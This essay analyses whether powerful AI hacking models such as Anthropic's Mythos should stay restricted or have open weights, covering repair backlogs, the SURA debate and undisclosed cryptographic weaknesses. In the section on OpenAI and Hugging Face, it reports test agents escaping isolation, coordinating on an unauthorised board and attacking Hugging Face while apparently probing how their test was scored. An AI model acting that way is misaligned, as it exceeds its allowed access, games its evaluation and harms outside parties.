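Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that about 150 more organisations would join. Outsiders found it hard to judge how much of this was due to the model. A critic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that Anthropic was praising a model that other people couldn't evaluate. The British government's AI Security Institute did have access, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*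 reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, considers the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its release caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning flaws into working attacks (*exploiting* them). The gain in *finding* flaws was unclear. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, spending on the search had surged at the same time, so nobody can tell how many of the flaws a weaker model would have found for the same money.

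This difference matters because a thief needs a working attack, while a vendor can often repair a flaw without one. Epoch AI's finding is therefore stronger evidence for keeping the model away from attackers than for the partners' need for this particular model. A working attack still helps defenders by proving that a reported flaw is real and urgent.

### 217 repairs

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed it and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes" (November 2026). Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the total. If those 217 fixes took the seven months since April, maintainers were finishing about 31 a month, and at that rate the rest would take 13 years.

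Repairs will probably go faster than that, because they take time to start and the ledger may be slow to record them. The partners may also be repairing their own products much faster, since a company like Apple can assign engineers to the job, while a volunteer maintainer may have only a few free hours a week. Still, the count suggests that fixing is now the bottleneck, at least for software that volunteers maintain.

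A maintainer has to confirm that the flaw exists, change the code without breaking anything else, test the change and release it. AI can help with all of this, but after the xz backdoor a maintainer has good reason to be wary of helpful changes from strangers. Users then have to install the new version, and the SharePoint attacks showed how long that can take.

If fixing is the bottleneck, giving the search tool to more people will mostly add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws unless they also help with repairs, which favours restricted access. But slow repairs also reduce the value of the head start that restricted access gives defenders, since it is meant to let them repair flaws before attackers find them. Whoever stores the full reports of unrepaired flaws also becomes a single point of failure, because anyone who stole them would have thousands of possible ways into other people's systems.

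The bottleneck in repairing flaws favours a mix of centralised and decentralised defence. Central operators are good at installing repairs. Microsoft, for example, cancelled a stolen signing key for every customer at once. But writing repairs for thousands of separate projects takes many people who know the code, and those people need money and time more than another list of flaws.

### A model that nobody can take back

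In 2026 some of Silicon Valley's biggest companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives the main argument on each side. Open weights are the only way for users to own an AI, rather than use it temporarily under a company's rules. But they also make it impossible to keep the AI from criminals.

Having their own copy of the model would help defenders. A hospital could search its systems for flaws without showing its code to an outside company or being on anyone's list of partners. Researchers could also repeat each other's tests on exactly the same model, which they can't do if a company changes or withdraws it.

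The objection to publishing weights is that nobody can recall them. If Anthropic discovers that a model it hosts is helping criminals, it can block them or shut the model down the same day. If it had published the weights, the criminals would keep their copies and could retrain the model to remove any safeguards. A company that restricts access at first can still publish the weights later, which is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. This reason is weaker if a similar open-weight model is already available. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that some people think small open models can do similar things to Mythos with the right setup.

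Both sides have money at stake. A company that sells chips or rents out computers can profit whichever model its customers run, and a company that builds products on AI saves money if the model is free. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, so a free rival limits what they can charge. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that both were preparing to sell shares to the public while trying to assure governments that their models were safe. OpenAI, too, planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also signals to investors that the model is powerful. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but they are a reason to prefer measurements by people who don't profit from the answer.

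### What a head start is worth

The value of restricted access depends on how fast defenders repair flaws and on whether the restriction delays attackers. Suppose a search has found 1,000 flaws, and opening the model to everyone would double the number of flaws repaired per month. Under the restricted plan, only a few partners have the model for the first seven months, and then everyone gets it. The table shows the results in *flaw-months*. One flaw-month is one flaw that attackers can find and use for one month.

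| Repairs a month under restricted access | Who has the model | If the restriction delays attackers by seven months | If attackers already have an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A few for seven months, then everyone | 225 | 4,775 |
| 100 | Everyone from the start | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | A few for seven months, then everyone | 21,600 | 28,400 |
| 10 | Everyone from the start | 25,000 | 25,000 |

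If repairs are fast and attackers have to wait, restricted access removes 91% of the exposure, because the partners fix 700 of the flaws before anyone can attack them. If repairs are slow, it removes only about 14%. If attackers already have an equally good model, restricted access increases exposure whether repairs are fast or slow, because its only effect is to keep defenders from helping.

Real attackers differ more than this. A criminal gang may have to wait for a public model, while an intelligence agency may have built or stolen one, so restricting access can delay the gang but not the agency. The assumption that open access doubles the repairs is also optimistic if volunteer maintainers lack the time to make them.

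OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect a long head start. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes a letter of 27 August in which they, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Some signatories sell protection against such attacks and may gain from the warning, but it also weakens the case for OpenAI and Anthropic's own restricted programmes, which need time to work.

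### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Restricted access also depends on the company keeping control of its model. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

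The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who want the companies to stop, add that agents had begun escaping their limits inside OpenAI in May. They say the company gave its first public account at the end of July, and people learned only in August that things were much worse than it had implied. They also mention a similar incident with an Anthropic model.

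OpenAI had kept outsiders from using its agents for hacking, but the agents still hacked targets outside the company. This is strong evidence against assuming that a company can contain a model because the company is capable and well funded. It is much weaker evidence for publishing the weights, because then thousands of people could run the same kind of test, many with worse isolation. It also supports letting outsiders inspect a company's tests, since METR's investigation gave the public a fuller account than OpenAI had.

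The choice of victim is awkward for supporters of open weights too. People can run an open-weight model anywhere, but many download it from the same few platforms. An intruder who could alter the files on one of these platforms might reach users who had chosen open weights to avoid depending on one company. It would help if users checked their downloads against hashes published elsewhere.

### Nineteen days without two models

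On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026), which reports this, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the president's June order on AI disclaimed any licensing requirement. ASIS International reports that earlier that year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain security risk, until a court put the label on hold.

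A hospital that used one of those models to watch for intruders would have gone without it for 19 days, however careful the hospital and Anthropic had been. Singer and Bishop warn about this coercion. A government could not have withdrawn an open-weight model in the same way, because it would have had to find every copy.

But the power to withdraw a model is also one of the main advantages of keeping it closed. If a model proved dangerous, people would want someone to be able to switch it off within a day. No one can guarantee customers that the authorities will withdraw a model when, and only when, they should. However, a hospital can keep a weaker open-weight model on its own computers as a backup.

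### Should careful companies try to stay ahead?

Project Glasswing is based on the idea that a careful company with a lead can use it to protect everyone else. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) defends a much larger version of this idea, about superintelligence. His Plan A is a worldwide pause in AI development, which he hopes would last for decades. Plan C is the fallback if the race continues. It relies on the companies that take *alignment* seriously, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. These companies agree to pause just before AI becomes superintelligent. They use their lead over less careful rivals to do alignment research, with help from their most advanced models, and release a safer AI just before the rivals catch up.

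Alexander uses the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for the view that careful companies must stop even if others carry on, that their employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI whatever other countries do. He thinks people should work hard for Plan A, which offers the best chance of survival. But he worries that the plan may fail, and that careful people who had already left the race would then have handed it to careless ones.

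Buterin (2026) replied to Alexander four weeks later in *Contra Scott on SURA*, claiming only medium confidence. He borrows Alexander's distinction between *asymmetric weapons*, such as logical argument, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric ones, such as violence, which work equally well for anybody. Buterin thinks Plan C is also symmetric, because any company can decide that it is the careful one and race for that reason. He finds the plan much gentler in tone than the openly nationalistic case for winning the race, but the same in practice.

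EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports Buterin's view that if several companies adopted Plan C, each would see the others' decisions as dangerous, leading to confrontation and an arms race. He also thinks a narrow group of executives and officials might end up governing advanced AI. The article describes Plan C as including a worldwide halt to rivals' work, which is harsher than Alexander's definition, in which the careful companies pause only their own work.

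A made-up example shows where the two disagree. Suppose there are two companies, and each believes that its own AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's a 30% chance. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the hurry adds 5 percentage points to the risk. If both pause, the risk falls to 5%. Each company then sees these risks:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
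| **We pause** | 5% | 30% |
| **We race** | 10% | 25% |

Alexander's ranking follows from these numbers. A mutual pause is best, but if the rival won't pause, racing is safer than stopping alone. However, the two companies can't both be the safer one. If each company's AI really has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the risk is 20% if one company stops and 25% if both race. Racing together therefore raises the risk, even though each company joins the race believing that it is making the world safer.

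In this example, joining the race helps only if the danger added by hurrying is less than half the difference in risk between the two companies. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether some companies are much safer than others, and whether a company can judge fairly if it is one of them. Buterin has good reason to doubt that it can. Whether some companies are much safer is an open question, though even CA23 (2026), who criticises Anthropic's strategy in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, lists in Anthropic's favour that its models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's.

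Alexander answered Buterin in early December, and Pace (2026) quotes part of the answer in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander repeats that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree, but he rejects the idea that people should press the better side to give up when bargaining fails. For example, he wants countries to avoid war, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army.

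Pace offers other comparisons that he thinks fit better. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow Mexico's government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. He asks whether the government, if it foiled the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. His comparison fits better than Alexander's if any company's superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but less well if a careful company could make one fairly safe.

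*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes an option between stopping for good and racing, in which one company stops its work on more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. In the example above, this would risk a few months of the company's lead for a chance of reaching the 5% outcome. Irving also doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing. Better ways to verify a pause would help with both problems.

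The lead may also be too short to be useful. Alexander uses leads of two and six months as examples, but CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than one month it can use. Outsiders also can't be sure that a company would use its lead this way. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, objects that companies kept releasing more capable ones. A few weeks is too short to test a change in policy, but the releases so far provide no evidence that companies will slow down.

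Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look. He agrees with Alexander that a worldwide pause probably won't happen, so people need to prepare for a world without one. But he expects that employees who quit and explain why would, on balance, help with both plans.

Buterin's alternative combines open models, defences spread among many parties, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also favours splitting a model's weights, presumably among several holders so that none controls the whole model. These measures would limit what one company could do with its lead. He would have to accept that publishing strong models also helps careless companies catch up and leaves less time for anyone who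 wants to pause.

### A weakness with no name

By late 2026, AI companies also had to decide what to do with flaws in mathematics, which no vendor can patch. On 2 December, three US government bodies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

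Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the warnings were about weaknesses the two companies had found separately while testing unreleased models. They had told the government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, and that they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years early.

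There is fairly good evidence that the weaknesses are real. Two competing companies reported them, and Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record (December 2026). It is harder to tell how serious they are. The Financial Times reported that they don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, says that people who described encryption as "cracked" were exaggerating.

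In July, by contrast, Anthropic published its attack on HAWK along with one on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the attack worked only on a version with fewer rounds than the real one. Publishing the two attacks let other people examine the work and did little harm, because neither threatened a system in use.

Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to check, because once the finder shares the code, anyone can see whether it recovers keys. An attack that only saves some time, like the one on AES, is harder to check. A proof that a computer can check helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. Outsiders could make neither kind of check in December.

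There is a strong case for keeping the methods secret for now. A vendor can repair a flaw in a program and send out an update within days, but when the flaw is in an algorithm's mathematics, everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it, which can take years. Publishing the method now would give it to attackers while hospitals were still using the old algorithm.

Keeping the algorithm's name secret is harder to defend. A hospital can't replace everything at once, and without the name it doesn't know whether to start with its stored records, its website or the signatures on its updates. The companies and the governments they have briefed do know, so they can protect themselves in the right order. A government could also use the weakness to spy on others before they replaced the algorithm. Publishing the name would tell attackers where to look, and if they had AI to search for the weakness,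 that might be most of the help they needed. How much it would help them depends on the weakness, which outsiders can't see.

The secrecy also creates the problem that Buterin described with voting machines. Even if the companies and the NSA are honest, they can't show a foreign government that they have told it everything it needs to know. That government must either replace expensive systems on their word or ignore a warning that may be true.

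The companies could make themselves easier to check without publishing the attack. They could write down what they found and when, add a long random number so that nobody could guess the text, and publish a hash of the whole document. When they later released the document, anyone could confirm that they hadn't changed it. This wouldn't prove today that the contents were true, but it would stop the companies from later changing their account of how long they had known. They could also agree now on a date for naming the algorithm, as security researchers often give a vendor 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it.

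The companies could also prove that the attack works, if it can recover whole keys. An independent laboratory would create a new key pair, keep the private key and give the companies the public one. If they produced the private key, the laboratory would know that they had a real attack and roughly how long it took, but not how it worked. The laboratory would have to know which algorithm was involved, which would make it another trusted party, so it would be best to have several laboratories, in countries that don't trust each other.

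The companies argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but it also means that a weakness kept secret may not stay secret. If adversaries will find the same weakness in a year, a hospital could still be using the old algorithm then, having moved slowly because nobody told it what was wrong.

### Early access or access for everyone?

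To test whether restricted access delays attackers, researchers could compare the flaws found by a restricted model with those found by a public one. One team would search a set of programs with the restricted model, and another would search the same programs with the best open-weight model and an equal budget. If the restricted model found 400 flaws and the open one found 300, with 60 on both lists, the open model would have found only 15% of the restricted model's list. Restricting access would then be keeping most of those flaws from attackers, at least for now. If 280 flaws were on both lists, attackers could find 70% of the 400 without the restricted model, and there would be much less reason to keep it from ordinary defenders.

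The same numbers give a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If the two searches are independent, the open model should find the same share of all flaws as it finds of the restricted list. Its 300 flaws would then be 15% of the total, so the total would be 2,000. The true number is probably higher, because both models will tend to find the easy flaws. If the total is in the thousands and maintainers repair 31 a month, more searching won't make anyone much safer until more people are doing repairs.

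The researchers would have to repeat the comparison every few months, because open models improve. They should also test how well each model exploits flaws, since Epoch AI found Mythos Preview's clearest advantage there. A restriction might be worth keeping to limit who can exploit flaws, even after it no longer usefully limits who can find them.

Project Glasswing could supply the other half of the evidence. The next time Anthropic has more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the rest after six months. The useful measures are how many serious flaws each group repaired, how many of its customers installed the repairs, and how many suffered a break-in through a flaw the model could have found. The number of flaws found would be much less useful. An outside body should do the counting, because Anthropic is selling the model.
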